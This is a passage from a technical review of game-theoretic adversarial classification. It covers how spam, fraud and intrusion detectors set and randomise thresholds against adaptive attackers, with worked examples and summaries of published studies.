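Most of X3's equilibrium error consists of false positives. Halving the malicious items' values moves their mean to 2 and packs them closely together, so the classifier flags everything between about 1.4 and 3.3. That interval also contains many innocuous items, so the attack raises the false-positive rate from 7% to 34%, while the share of malicious items that get through rises only from 7% to 11%.

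That false-positive rate is also hard to predict. About 11% of malicious items get through at any multiplier between 0.4 and 0.6, so the attacker has little reason to prefer one over another, but the false-positive rate is 39% at 0.4 and 25% at 0.6. Kantarcioglu and Xi recommend checking the owner's best and worst payoffs when several equilibria give the attacker the same gain. The same check makes sense for near-ties, because a small error in the estimated penalty could change which one the attacker is predicted to choose.

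A second simulation used five features, with 30% of the data malicious. When each feature was used alone, the one with the lowest initial error (0.048) had the highest error at equilibrium (0.300), even though it also had the heaviest penalty. That error equals the malicious share, which suggests that the classifier was passing everything. The attacker gave up only about 18% of the profit to achieve this. Another feature's error started much higher, at 0.150, but rose only to 0.152. Its malicious values were already widely spread, so the attacker gained little by transforming them.

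### Passing or blocking everything

If a transformation makes the two classes identical, the owner can do no better than pass everything or block everything, as with the AD-SVM at its most extreme settings. The owner blocks everything if missed items would do more total harm than false positives, and passes everything if the reverse is true.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues consider one blacklisted word that appears in 80% of spam and 10% of innocuous mail. Spam makes up 80% of all mail, and the spammer disguises the word with probability T. At first, the filter flags messages that contain the word, so it detects 80% of spam and has a false-positive rate of 10%.

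Suppose a false positive costs three times as much as a missed spam message. The filter passes messages without the word as long as

0.8 × (share of spam without the word) ≤ 3 × 0.2 × 0.9.

The spammer can disguise the word until 67.5% of spam lacks it, which happens at T = 19/32. Beyond that, messages without the word would be so likely to be spam that the owner would do better to block all mail. The spammer would then earn nothing, so it stops at the limit. The filter still flags the word, and its false-positive rate stays at 10%, but its detection rate falls to 32.5%.

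If a false positive counts six times as much, blocking all mail is never worthwhile. The spammer can then disguise the word until flagging it isn't worthwhile either, which happens at T = 13/16. The filter passes everything, so its detection and false-positive rates both fall to zero. The spammer had been restrained by the possibility that the filter would block all mail, which no longer exists once false positives count heavily enough.

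Checking more words doesn't remove the problem if the words are independent. A spammer who can change each one can match its frequency in innocuous mail, so the filter again passes or blocks everything. Penalizing changes heavily does help. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues simulated 25 such words and used their shortcut to compare all 2,300 sets of three. The error rates ranged from 0.051 to 0.507. The best and worst sets both separated the classes well at the start, but heavy penalties for changes protected the words in the best sets.

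Equilibria of this kind can be hard to find numerically. In another example, multiplying the malicious items by exactly 0.6 makes the classes identical, and the classifier passes everything. At any other multiplier, the classifier can use the remaining difference, and the attacker gains much less. A random search is unlikely to try exactly 0.6, so it would make the classifier look much safer than it is.

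### Loan applications

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues tested the method on loan records that they downloaded in February 2010 from Lending Club, an online lender. The lender checked credit reports but never verified some other information, such as home ownership. Applicants could therefore lie about some features more easily than others.

The innocuous class consisted of loans that borrowers had repaid or were repaying on time. The malicious class included loans that the lender had written off or that were more than 30 days late. Because there were too few bad loans, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues added applications marked "Removed", which may mean just that the applicant didn't finish a form. They made these applications look riskier by lowering the credit score by three bands, tripling the debt-to-income ratio and the share of available credit in use, and cutting the monthly income to a third.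 The resulting dataset had 5,850 records with 15 features, in two classes of roughly equal size.

They found the transformations with their shortcut, applied them to the malicious records and trained a naive Bayes classifier on the result.

| Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No changes | 89.95% |
| All changes free | 61.52% in the text, 61.25% in the results table |
| Five credit features cost $500 per level to improve | 72.28% |
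| The better half of the features only | 70.92% |

The reward for a successful application was the average amount requested, about $8,979. Accuracy at costs of $300, $400 and $600 a level was similar to accuracy at $500. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues conclude that the lender doesn't need to prepare for the worst case. Preparing for it could force the lender to charge every borrower more interest.

The accuracies depend partly on how the malicious class was built. Four features of the removed applications were altered in the direction that makes those applications easiest to recognise, so 89.95% probably overstates how well the classifier would do on real applications. Many of the genuine late payers may also have told the truth and then lost a job, in which case they were not attackers.

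The two results under attack are uncertain for another reason. Applicants who could change everything for free could copy good applicants exactly, which would reduce accuracy to 50%, so 61% isn't the worst case. With the $500 penalty, the shortcut may instead understate accuracy, because it counts the whole loan as the reward for each feature changed. An applicant who made all the suggested changes could therefore spend more than the loan is worth.

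The study doesn't report the false-positive rate, here the share of good applicants that the lender refuses. With classes of equal size, an accuracy of 72.28% means only that the detection rate is about 45 percentage points above the false-positive rate. The lender might refuse no good applicants and catch 45% of the bad ones, or catch all the bad ones and refuse 55% of the good ones. The argument about losing good borrowers depends on which of these cases is closer to the actual result.

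### Who moves first

In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) object to two models in which the attacker moves first, because an owner who sees the attacker's transformation before choosing a classifier has only an ordinary training problem to solve. In their own game, the owner commits to a classifier and the attacker responds after seeing it.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues argue that the owner has already made an important first move by choosing the features and the type of classifier. The attacker then disguises its items, and the owner adjusts the classifier's parameters in response. In practice, either side can be the one responding, depending on the stage of the contest. A spammer who tests messages against a filter before sending them is responding to the provider, who may then retrain the filter on the resulting spam.

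A small version of the botnet example shows how much the order can matter. Suppose there are 1,000 clean computers and 10 infected ones. Each infected computer can send either 100 or 20 emails a day. Each false alarm costs the owner 1. An infected computer that the detector misses costs the owner 10 if it sends 100 emails and 2 if it sends 20. A threshold of 50 emails flags 1% of clean computers, and a threshold of 10 flags 20%. The table gives the owner's total cost.

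| Detector | Bots send 100 | Bots send 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No alarms | 100 | 20 |
| Alarm above 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Alarm above 10 | 200 | 200 |

If the attacker moves first and sends 100, the owner will set the threshold at 50 and catch every bot. The attacker therefore sends 20, and the owner's best reply is to raise no alarms, which gives a loss of 20 and a false-positive rate of zero. If the owner moves first and switches off the alarms, the attacker will send 100. The owner therefore does best with a threshold of 50, which keeps the attacker at 20. The owner's loss is then 30 and the false-positive rate is 1%, even though the alarm never catches a bot. The three-word spam filter also produced more false positives when the owner had to commit first.

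The example also shows that the attacker-first equilibrium is stable only if the owner refits the classifier after every change the attacker makes. With the alarms off, the bots would gain by sending 100 again, and they hold back only if they expect the owner to reset the threshold immediately. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues describe the equilibrium as a point at which neither side has an incentive to change, which is true only if the owner's strategy includes this refitting. For feature X3, an attacker who stopped disguising items while the classifier still flagged only values from 1.4 to 3.3 would get 77% of them through, compared with 11% at the equilibrium. An owner who refits slowly should expect attackers to go back to sending undisguised items.

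### A classifier that commits first

In Brückner and Scheffer's game, the owner knows that the sender will see the weights w. The sender of an email with features x chooses new features x′ to minimise

loss(w·x′) + (ρ/2)‖x′ − x‖².

The attacker's loss grows with the email's score, because a high score gets the email blocked, and a larger ρ penalizes changes more heavily. If the loss is just the score itself, the attacker's best reply is x′ = x − w/ρ, which lowers every score by κ = ‖w‖²/ρ. The owner then trains on the lowered scores. To incur no hinge loss, a spam message must score at least 1 + κ before the change, and an innocuous one at most κ − 1.

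This version can cause false positives because it treats all senders as one player, and so assumes that innocuous email gets the same reduction as spam. If κ is above 1, an innocuous message can have a positive score without adding to the training loss. Its real sender probably won't change it, so the filter will flag it.

A logistic loss, log(1 + e^score), mostly avoids this. It is nearly flat at low scores, so senders whose mail already passes have little reason to change it. With ρ = 4, the model's senders added an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and 1.4 to each innocuous one. With ρ = 64, they added 7.1 words to spam and none to innocuous mail.

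Brückner and Scheffer, like Kantarcıoğlu and Xi, consider minimax training too pessimistic because the two sides' aims aren't exact opposites. In one simulation by Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, for example, realistic penalties on the attacker's changes halved the equilibrium error, from 0.111 when changes carried no penalty to 0.056.

### Moves made at the same time

In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) study a game in which the sender and the filter's owner choose at the same time, because the sender may not know the current filter and the owner may not know the next campaign. They look for a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's choice is a best reply to the other's.

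Such an equilibrium is useful to the owner only if it is unique. If there are two equilibria and each side plays its strategy from a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. The classifier-first game doesn't have this problem. The sender sees the classifier before replying, and the owner can prepare for the most harmful of the sender's best replies.

At least one Nash equilibrium exists if both sides have smooth convex losses, strictly positive curvature in their penalties for large weights and large changes, and bounded convex sets of choices. Brückner and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique if three more conditions hold:

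- The two losses have the same curvature at every score.
- The penalties on large weights and large changes are strong enough in combination.
- The cost of changing one email doesn't depend on changes to the others, or both sides give each email the same weight.

For their version of logistic regression with equally weighted emails, the second condition holds when

ρ_owner × ρ_sender ≥ 1.

The easier it is for senders to change their mail, the more strongly the owner must penalise large weights to guarantee a single equilibrium. If ρ_sender is 8, ρ_owner must be at least 1/8. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In tests, the algorithms still found a single equilibrium when the product of ρ_sender and ρ_owner was a quarter of the required minimum, but some runs failed or led to different equilibria when it was an eighth or a sixteenth. The proof replaces an earlier one by Brückner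 and Scheffer, in which Kanzow had found a mistake.

### Tests on later email

Both studies used the same four email collections, each containing 75,496 to 169,612 messages. They trained filters on 200 spam and 200 innocuous messages drawn from the oldest 4,000, then tested them on later mail in chronological order. Each filter's score was its F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. Twenty test periods in each collection gave 80 comparisons for every pair of filters.

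The table counts the statistically significant wins and losses of Brückner and Scheffer's classifier-first filter with logistic loss.

| Compared with | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SVM | 69 | 6 |
| Logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Classifier-first filter with worst-case loss | 48 | 9 |
| SVM trained against the worst rescaling of features | 30 | 18 |
| Simultaneous-move logistic regression | 16 | 14 |

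The wins over the two worst-case filters support the view that minimax training is too pessimistic, though the margin over the second is modest. The classifier-first and simultaneous-move filters performed nearly equally, so the order of moves made little difference.

These tests don't show how much of the advantage came from anticipating spammers. Nobody attacked the filters deliberately, and mail changes over several years for many other reasons. The advantage was small on the one collection that covered only a few months, and it shrank as the filters received more training emails. A method that was just better at learning from old, scarce data could produce the same pattern.

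Brückner and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which a simulated sender either changed nothing or played the equilibrium strategy. The table gives the F-measures of ordinary logistic regression and its simultaneous-move version.

| Collection | Ordinary, no attack | Game-based, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Game-based, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
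| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The game-based filter did better under attack on all four collections, but it sometimes did noticeably worse when there was no attack. On the email provider's mail, it lost 0.033 without an attack and gained only 0.013 with one, so it would be worth using there only if attacks were common. On the mailing lists, the loss was 0.003 and the gain 0.018. The simulated sender also followed the kind of strategy that the filter expected, though it worked out its changes from a different sample of email. Brückner and colleagues couldn't reliably estimate from recent mail how much a sender loses by changing its email, so a real filter would have to guess.

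Neither study reports false-positive rates, and they can't be worked out from the F-measure alone. With equal numbers of spam and innocuous messages, as in the simulated attack, an F-measure of 0.925 could mean that the filter caught 86% of spam with no false positives, or that it caught all the spam but flagged 16% of innocuous messages. Both studies also weighted every email equally in training, although they describe the provider as aiming to keep false positives close to zero.

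## Setting the alarm threshold against a rational attacker

A rational attacker who knows the alarm threshold can stay just below it. The classifier's owner, or defender, can lower the threshold, but will then flag more innocuous items. When false alarms are penalized or limited, the defender's best strategy is often to vary the threshold at random.

Suppose the defender chooses between a strict and a lax threshold while an attacker decides whether to attack. The strict threshold catches the attack, but the defender loses 3 to false alarms whether or not anyone attacks. The lax threshold causes no false alarms but misses the attack. If an attack is missed, the defender loses 4 and the attacker gains 4. If it is caught, the attacker loses 2. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

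| Threshold | Attack | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | −3 / −2 | −3 / 0 |
| Lax | −4 / 4 | 0 / 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender is always strict, the attacker stays out, so the defender could save 3 by switching to lax. The attacker would then attack, and the defender would go back to strict.

At equilibrium, both sides randomise. The defender is strict with probability s = 2/3, which makes the attacker's expected payoff from attacking, 4(1 − s) − 2s, equal to zero. The attacker attacks with probability a = 3/4, which makes the defender's expected loss under the lax threshold, 4a, equal to the loss of 3 under the strict threshold. The defender's expected loss is therefore 3.

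Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. If the defender's loss from false alarms rises from 3 to 3.5, the defender is still strict two thirds of the time, but the attacker attacks seven eighths of the time instead of three quarters.

A defender who can commit to a random rule does better. If the attacker knows that the threshold will be strict 67% of the time, an attack loses 0.02 on average, so the attacker doesn't attack. The defender's expected loss falls from 3 to 2.01 because the attacks stop, while the loss from false alarms is almost unchanged. A threshold that is always strict would also deter the attacker, but the defender's expected loss would be 3.

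The attacker has to believe the defender's commitment, but a defender who sees no attacks will be tempted to relax the threshold. Software that draws the threshold at random by a published rule can help. *Structural Limits of Soft Fusion in Multi-Warden Covert Communication* (2026) models the detection of hidden transmissions with a detector that draws a new threshold for each block of data. The detector's opponents know the probabilities but not the threshold drawn.

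### A price or a budget for false alarms

The cost of 3 puts a price on false alarms. The alternative is a budget, a maximum false-positive rate that the defender may not exceed. Yasodharan and Loiseau, in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, study both. With a price, the defender minimises

share of attacks missed + γ × false-positive rate,

where γ reflects how common attacks are and how much each kind of error matters. A defender who doesn't know how common attacks are can instead minimise missed attacks within the budget.

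Both methods appear in recent models. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) assigns a fixed penalty to each false alarm. *Covert Vehicle Misguidance and Its Detection* (2024) caps the false-positive rate.

A false-positive budget can also be a reason to randomise. Suppose the strict threshold in the example flags 3% of innocuous items and the lax one flags none. With an average budget of 2%, the defender can use the strict threshold two thirds of the time, which is just enough to remove the attacker's profit. With a budget of 1%, the defender can use it only a third of the time, and an attack earns 2 on average.

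### Thresholds on the attacker's reward

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio analyse a game with many possible attacks and no restriction on the form of the classifier. They compare it to the inspection game, in which a smuggler tries to get past a customs inspector.

Item v earns the attacker a reward R(v), and a caught attacker pays c_d. The payoffs are

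attacker's payoff = R(v) − c_d if the defender flags v, and R(v) otherwise;

defender's payoff = −(attacker's payoff) − [(1 − p)/p] × c_fa × false-positive rate.

Here p is again the share of items that are malicious, and c_fa is the cost of one false alarm. The factor (1 − p)/p is the number of innocuous items for each malicious one.

In this model, the attacker keeps the reward even when caught. Dritsoula and colleagues give the example of a malicious app that earns advertising money before the app store removes it. In that example, c_d is the income the app would have earned later. They acknowledge that the model doesn't fit a spam filter that blocks messages before anyone reads them. It also doesn't fit tax fraud, because c_d is the same for every attack, while the fine for tax fraud usually depends on the amount.

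They prove that the defender needs only thresholds on the attacker's reward. The proof has three steps:

1. The payoffs depend on the defender's strategy only through the probability of flagging each item.
2. At equilibrium, among items that occur in innocuous data, an item with a higher reward is at least as likely to be flagged as one with a lower reward.
3. The defender can produce any such pattern by drawing a threshold at random and flagging every item whose reward reaches it.

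With n possible items, this cuts the number of classifiers to consider from 2ⁿ to n + 1.

The attacker must be indifferent between all the items it uses, so each extra unit of reward has to raise the expected penalty by one unit. The probability of flagging an item therefore rises by 1/c_d for each unit of reward. The defender must also be indifferent about flagging these items. If P(v) is the share of innocuous items equal to v, this requires the attacker to use v with probability

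α(v) = [(1 − p)/p] × (c_fa/c_d) × P(v).

The defender would always flag v if the attacker used it more often, and never flag it if the attacker used it less often. The attacker therefore imitates the innocuous distribution, but only among the items with the highest rewards.

In their main numerical example, a user can access a server up to 100 times, and each access is worth 1 to an attacker. The number of accesses by an innocuous user follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 20. One user in five is an attacker, c_d is 120 and c_fa is 140. The table gives results calculated from these values. The defender's loss is per attacker and includes the cost of false alarms.

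| Defender's rule | Attacker's payoff | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always flag 24 or more | 23 | 18.9% | 0% | 128.9 |
| Always flag 32 or more (best fixed threshold) | 31 | 0.3% | 0% | 32.8 |
| Random threshold at equilibrium | 23 | 0.5% | 2.1% | 25.5 |

The random threshold limits the attacker to the same payoff as a fixed threshold of 24, with about one fortieth of the false positives. It flags a user with 24 accesses about 0.8% of the time and a user with 100 accesses 64% of the time. Few innocuous users make as many as 100 accesses, so the high flagging rate at that level causes few false positives.

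The detection rate is only 2.1% because attackers mostly choose levels just above 23, where the defender seldom raises an alarm. Although this rate would look poor in an ordinary evaluation, the threshold is useful because it makes larger attacks unprofitable. The same rule would have a much higher detection rate in a test on a fixed set of large attacks.

The formula for α(v) also implies that precision equals c_fa/(c_fa + c_d) where both sides are indifferent, or 54% in this example. This value doesn't depend on the base rate because attackers adjust how often they use each item until flagging it just breaks even.

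A higher false-alarm penalty raises the thresholds, which helps the attacker. Doubling c_fa to 280 in the example cuts the false-positive rate from 0.45% to 0.18% and raises the attacker's payoff from 23 to 25. Dritsoula and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, where the attacker's payoff rose in steps. They conclude that the attacker needs only a rough estimate of the penalty.

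Committing to the random rule in advance brings no further benefit here, because the defender gains whatever a caught attacker loses, which makes the game equivalent to a zero-sum one. If the defender in the opening example also gained 2 from each caught attacker, the equilibrium loss would be 2 even without commitment. Whether a defender should announce a random rule therefore depends partly on whether catching an attacker has any value beyond preventing the damage.

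Dritsoula and colleagues also tested a second feature, the share of a user's connections that fail. Adding it helped the defender most when the attacker didn't know about it. Once the attacker knew, the defender still did better than with one feature, but much of the benefit was gone. A defender who buys new data based on a test against unsuspecting attackers may therefore spend too much on it.

### Operating points on a ROC curve

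Most detectors produce a score, and the defender chooses the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. Each point on the curve is an operating point. The usual method is to choose the one with the lowest expected loss, given the base rate and the loss from each kind of error.

Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, object that this ignores attackers who adapt to the chosen operating point. In their example, an attacker guesses passwords on a server and decides how many to try per second. The defender sets the rate that triggers an inspection. If that rate is too low, the defender flags users who have forgotten their passwords.

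The model has equal numbers of rational attackers and attackers who never adapt. The ROC curve describes how well the detector catches the attackers who never adapt. A rational attacker chooses an attack intensity and evades detection if the threshold is at or above that intensity. The reward for an undetected attack rises with intensity, up to 10, and a caught attacker loses 2. The defender loses 15 times the false-positive rate to false alarms.

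Lisý and colleagues applied this to ROC curves from a real intrusion detection system, comparing random thresholds with the best single threshold against a rational attacker. Over 34 curves, a defender who committed to a random rule in advance cut the expected cost by 5% to 20%, averaging 15%. When both sides chose at the same time, the reduction was 0.5% to 14%, averaging 9%. Randomizing between only two thresholds gave much of the benefit.

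The false-positive rates are far too high for most security work. In the main examples, the defender used the threshold best suited to non-adapting attackers 54% of the time, but 13.5% of the time it used one that flags nearly 80% of innocuous events. That threshold adds almost 11 percentage points to the average false-positive rate. The reductions in cost depend on the price of 15, and a realistic price for a busy network could rule out such thresholds.

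A heavier penalty on caught attackers reduces the need for strict thresholds. Lisý and colleagues varied the penalty from 0.1 to 20 in the tests with two thresholds, and the defender used the stricter threshold less often as the penalty rose. At a penalty of 5, a sufficiently strict threshold could stop rational attacks altogether. Likewise, if a caught attacker in the opening example lost 8 instead of 2, the defender would need to be strict only a third of the time.

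When an ROC curve has a dent, designers often replace an operating point in the dent with a random mix of the points on either side, which gives the same false-positive rate and a higher detection rate. But a rational attacker may respond to the mix by choosing a more harmful attack than before, so this repair is safe only if attacks stay the same.

### A hard limit on the false-positive rate

Petrova, Horak and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection*, give the defender a fixed false-positive budget. An undetected attack f earns R(f) and a caught one earns nothing. If the defender wants to hold the attacker's expected reward to V, every attack has to satisfy

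(1 − probability of flagging f) × R(f) ≤ V.

The lowest flagging probability that achieves this is

max(0, 1 − V/R(f)).

The defender then searches for the smallest V that keeps the average flagging probability of innocuous events within the budget.

Suppose 90% of innocuous uploads are 10 MB, 9% are 50 MB and 1% are 200 MB, and a data thief wants to upload as much as possible. With a false-positive budget of 5%, V is about 27 MB. The defender flags uploads at random, choosing none of the 10 MB uploads, 46% of the 50 MB ones and 86% of the 200 MB ones. A fixed rule within the same budget could flag all the 200 MB uploads but not all the 50 MB ones, so the thief would send 50 MB undetected, nearly twice what the thief can expect to steal when the defender randomises.

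This formula requires the defender to see the attacker's action separately. In practice, a thief may upload data while the computer's owner is uploading too, and the defender sees only the total. For that case, Petrova and colleagues train a neural network in repeated rounds. In each round, they find the best attack on the current detector and adjust the network to flag it more often, with a penalty that grows when false positives exceed the budget.

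The test used 20,000 real queries to the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. Thieves can smuggle data out of a network by hiding it in the names they look up. The detector grouped queries over 20 seconds and used their total length, total entropy (a measure of randomness) and number of special symbols. The attacker's reward was length multiplied by entropy, and the budget was 5%.

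The first two columns of figures below come from the study, and the last is calculated from them.

| Detector | Attacker's best expected reward | Reward if that attack passes | Chance of flagging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-based network | 58.75 | 146.69 | 60% |
| Principal component analysis | 85.83 | 167.17 | 49% |
| Isolation forest | 86.74 | 217.94 | 60% |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.38 | 188.22 | 54% |
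| Cluster-based outlier detection | 131.00 | 231.61 | 43% |

The attacker could expect a 46% higher payoff against the best standard detector than against the game-based one. The isolation forest and the game-based network flagged the attacker's best choice equally often, but the best attack against the isolation forest was worth almost 50% more. Comparing detection rates alone would not have shown this difference.

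The results cover one dataset and an attacker whose aim the detector had in effect learned in training. A 5% false-positive rate would also produce an enormous number of alarms on a large network that checks its traffic every 20 seconds. On new data, the false-positive rate can exceed the 5% limit. It averaged between 4.76% and 5.54% in the synthetic tests that mixed innocuous and malicious activity.

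### Card fraud

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) extends the model of Dritsoula and colleagues to several types of attacker. The defender knows how common each type is but not which one sent a given item. The extension also lets gains and losses vary from item to item and drops the assumption that a caught attacker keeps the reward.

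If the defender is willing to let attackers of type i earn G_i on average, the required flagging probability for an item is the largest value, over all types, of

(gain if missed − G_i) / (gain if missed + loss if caught),

or zero if all these values are negative. With one type, a gain of 4, a loss of 2 and G = 0, this gives the two thirds of the opening example. To apply the rule, the defender draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and flags the item if its flagging probability is at least that number. The defender has to choose only one number, G_i, for each type of attacker, however many features the items have.

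Roussillon and Loiseau illustrated this with 284,807 card payments made by European cardholders in September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They used only the amount of each payment and replaced the real frauds with a modelled attacker. A thief who spends A euros gains A if the payment goes through and nothing if the bank blocks it. Blocking a valid payment costs the bank ℓ × A. The bank then flags a payment of A euros with probability max(0, 1 − G/A).

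The tested values of ℓ ranged from 0.006 to 0.074. At the lowest value, the bank flags about 90% of 700-euro payments, which limits the thief's expected gain to about 70 euros. At the highest, it flags about 10% of them, and the thief's expected gain is about 630 euros.

Roussillon and Loiseau don't report false-positive rates for this test, but their model implies an upper limit. Raising G by one euro costs the bank one euro per fraud, and it saves ℓ euros on each valid payment above G. At the best G, these balance, so that

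share of valid payments above G = p / [(1 − p)ℓ].

This share is 29% at ℓ = 0.006 and 2.3% at ℓ = 0.074. The false-positive rate must be lower, because the bank flags only some of the payments above G. If ℓ falls below about 0.0017, the bank does best to block every payment.

Most alarms are false even at equilibrium, where precision is ℓ/(1 + ℓ). About 1 flagged payment in 15 is fraudulent at ℓ = 0.074, and about 1 in 168 at ℓ = 0.006. The bank accepts this because, in the model, blocking a valid payment costs far less than missing a fraud. In practice, a customer who changes banks after an embarrassing refusal may cost the bank far more than 0.6% of the payment. Roussillon and Loiseau present the example as an illustration rather than a system ready for use, and it doesn't show how real thieves would respond.

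### Unequal treatment

A random threshold can block one of two identical payments and approve the other. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) notes that the same person may get different decisions on different occasions, which conflicts with ordinary ideas of fairness.

Fixed thresholds also have a fairness problem when people can adapt. In the earlier loan example, the lender set a threshold of 7 because applicants could raise their scores by 2 points. An applicant who starts at 5 therefore gets the loan, while one who starts at 4.99 doesn't. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove under mild conditions that every useful fixed threshold creates such a jump, both in the decisions people receive and in the effort they spend adapting. A random threshold can remove the jump if it is spread widely enough. If the lender draws the threshold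 uniformly at random between 6 and 8, the chance of acceptance rises steadily from 0 for applicants who start at 4 to 1 for those who start at 6.

Their applicants respond to the threshold after the lender draws it, whereas deterrence requires that attackers don't know the draw. The smoothing still helps innocuous users who don't adapt. In the server example, someone with 30 accesses is only 1/120 more likely to be flagged than someone with 29. But users with similar chances can still get different outcomes, and a customer whose payment the bank has blocked may not accept a random draw as a reason.

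### Learning the rule and trying again

Attackers can also probe a random filter, but this may do little harm if they only want to learn the rule. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) assumes that everyone already knows the probabilities and that the defender draws a new classifier for each decision. The best random rule can't be worse than the best fixed one, because a fixed rule is a random rule that puts all its probability on one classifier. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives single-feature examples where a random rule is more accurate than any fixed one.

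On three datasets, Geary and Gouk tested classifiers that choose between two decision trees at random with equal probability. These beat the best single tree when features were neither very easy nor very hard to change. They also compared randomising with keeping a fixed classifier secret. Secrecy sometimes worked better while people acted alone, but it lost its advantage once they pooled a few observations. Randomising kept its advantage because past decisions don't reveal which tree will be drawn next.

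Repeating the same attack is more dangerous. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* points out that a randomised classifier that is right 99% of the time on an item will probably make a mistake within a few hundred attempts. After 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one mistake is 95%. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that defences should avoid randomness where possible if attackers know how the defence works. It finds that randomness can make a deployed defence less secure than its deterministic counterpart, and that removing it makes the defence easier to evaluate.

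Retrying matters more when a failed attempt costs the attacker less. In the server example, each caught attack costs 120, so another attempt at any level earns no more than 23 on average. In the card example, the thief loses nothing when a payment is blocked. A thief who can keep retrying a 700-euro payment that the bank flags 90% of the time needs ten attempts on average to get it through, and gains 700 euros instead of the 70 that the model predicts. The bank could prevent this by blocking the card after the first flagged payment. But a thief could still make many payments of 70 euros, which the rule never flags, so the bank would also have to count payments over time.

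## What happens when the attacker's motives are misjudged

A bank that flags payments by how much a thief gains from them has to know that gain, but defenders often have to guess. Suppose the owner of the three-word spam filter is certain that a delivered message is worth 3 to the spammer, enough to justify adding two words, when it is really worth only 1.5. Spammers then leave messages containing only "free" unchanged. The filter passes these messages because the owner expected spammers to disguise them, and it catches 22.4% of spam instead of 80%.

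The opposite mistake does less harm. An owner who assumes 1.5 when the true value is 3 still catches 80% of spam, but flags 5% of innocuous mail instead of 2.5%. An owner who sees even a 5% chance that the true value is 1.5 should accept those extra false positives, as should one who expects 5% of spam to arrive undisguised.

### Putting probabilities on the attacker's choices

Naveiro and colleagues build this kind of doubt into the filter with adversarial risk analysis. The defender treats the attacker's choice as a random event and estimates its probabilities by simulating the attacker's decision many times:

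1. Train an ordinary classifier on unmodified mail to estimate how common spam is and how often each message occurs in each class.
2. Choose a probability distribution for everything unknown about the spammer: the gain from a delivered message, the loss from a blocked one, the cost of a change, the appetite for risk, and the spammer's belief about whether the filter will flag a given message.
3. Draw a value from each distribution and find the change that maximises the spammer's expected utility. After many draws, the share in which the spammer turns message x into x′ is an estimate of the probability q(x → x′).
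4. When x′ arrives, consider every message it could have come from and choose the verdict with the higher expected utility.

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the owner flags x′ when

P(+) × Σ_x q(x → x′) P(x | +) > P(−) × P(x′ | −).

The sum includes x′ itself because the spammer may have changed nothing. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the owner knows the spammer's payoffs, so every q is 0 or 1.

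The spammer's belief about the filter is the hardest part to model. It depends on what the filter's owner will do, which depends on what the owner expects the spammer to do, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues stop after one round. They centre the spammer's belief on the filter's estimate of the probability that the message is spam, and add an adjustable amount of uncertainty.

### Error rates in the spam tests

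In the one-word test on Spambase, the filter looked for 54 words. The spammer gained 5 points for a delivered message, lost 5 for a blocked one, and lost 0.5 for adding a word. Naveiro and colleagues also tested two added words on three email collections. The table gives average error rates when both kinds of error are equally bad.

| Collection | Words the spammer may add | Naive Bayes: false positives / missed spam | Risk analysis: false positives / missed spam |
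|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1 | 6.8% / 50.0% | 1.9% / 17.7% |
| Spambase | 2 | 6.6% / 60.1% | 3.7% / 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 2 | 28.3% / 100% | 13.2% / 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam | 2 | 4.0% / 100% | 3.9% / 5.7% |

The published table has 0.680 where the first row has 6.8%. That must be a misprint for 0.068, since only 0.068 fits the published accuracy of 0.761.

The filter misses far less spam than naive Bayes in all four rows. False positives fall by more than half on Enron-Spam but hardly at all on Ling-Spam.

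Some of the rise in false positives from 1.9% to 3.7% on Spambase comes from sampling. The number of possible original messages grows quickly with the number of words a spammer may add, so the two-word tests used a random sample half the size of the full set. With one added word, sampling at the same rate gave 2.7% false positives and 19.9% missed spam. Cutting the sample to a tenth lowered false positives to 1.6% but raised missed spam to 37%. This is probably because the filter flags a message only when the estimated sum exceeds the threshold by two standard deviations, so messages with noisy estimates usually get through.

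These tests provide little evidence about misjudged gains. The owner assumed the spammer's gain had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of only 0.1, and the simulated spammer's gain was exactly 5. Delivery was worth 10 more to the spammer than being blocked, while each word reduced the payoff by 0.5, so a spammer with half that gain would have behaved in much the same way.

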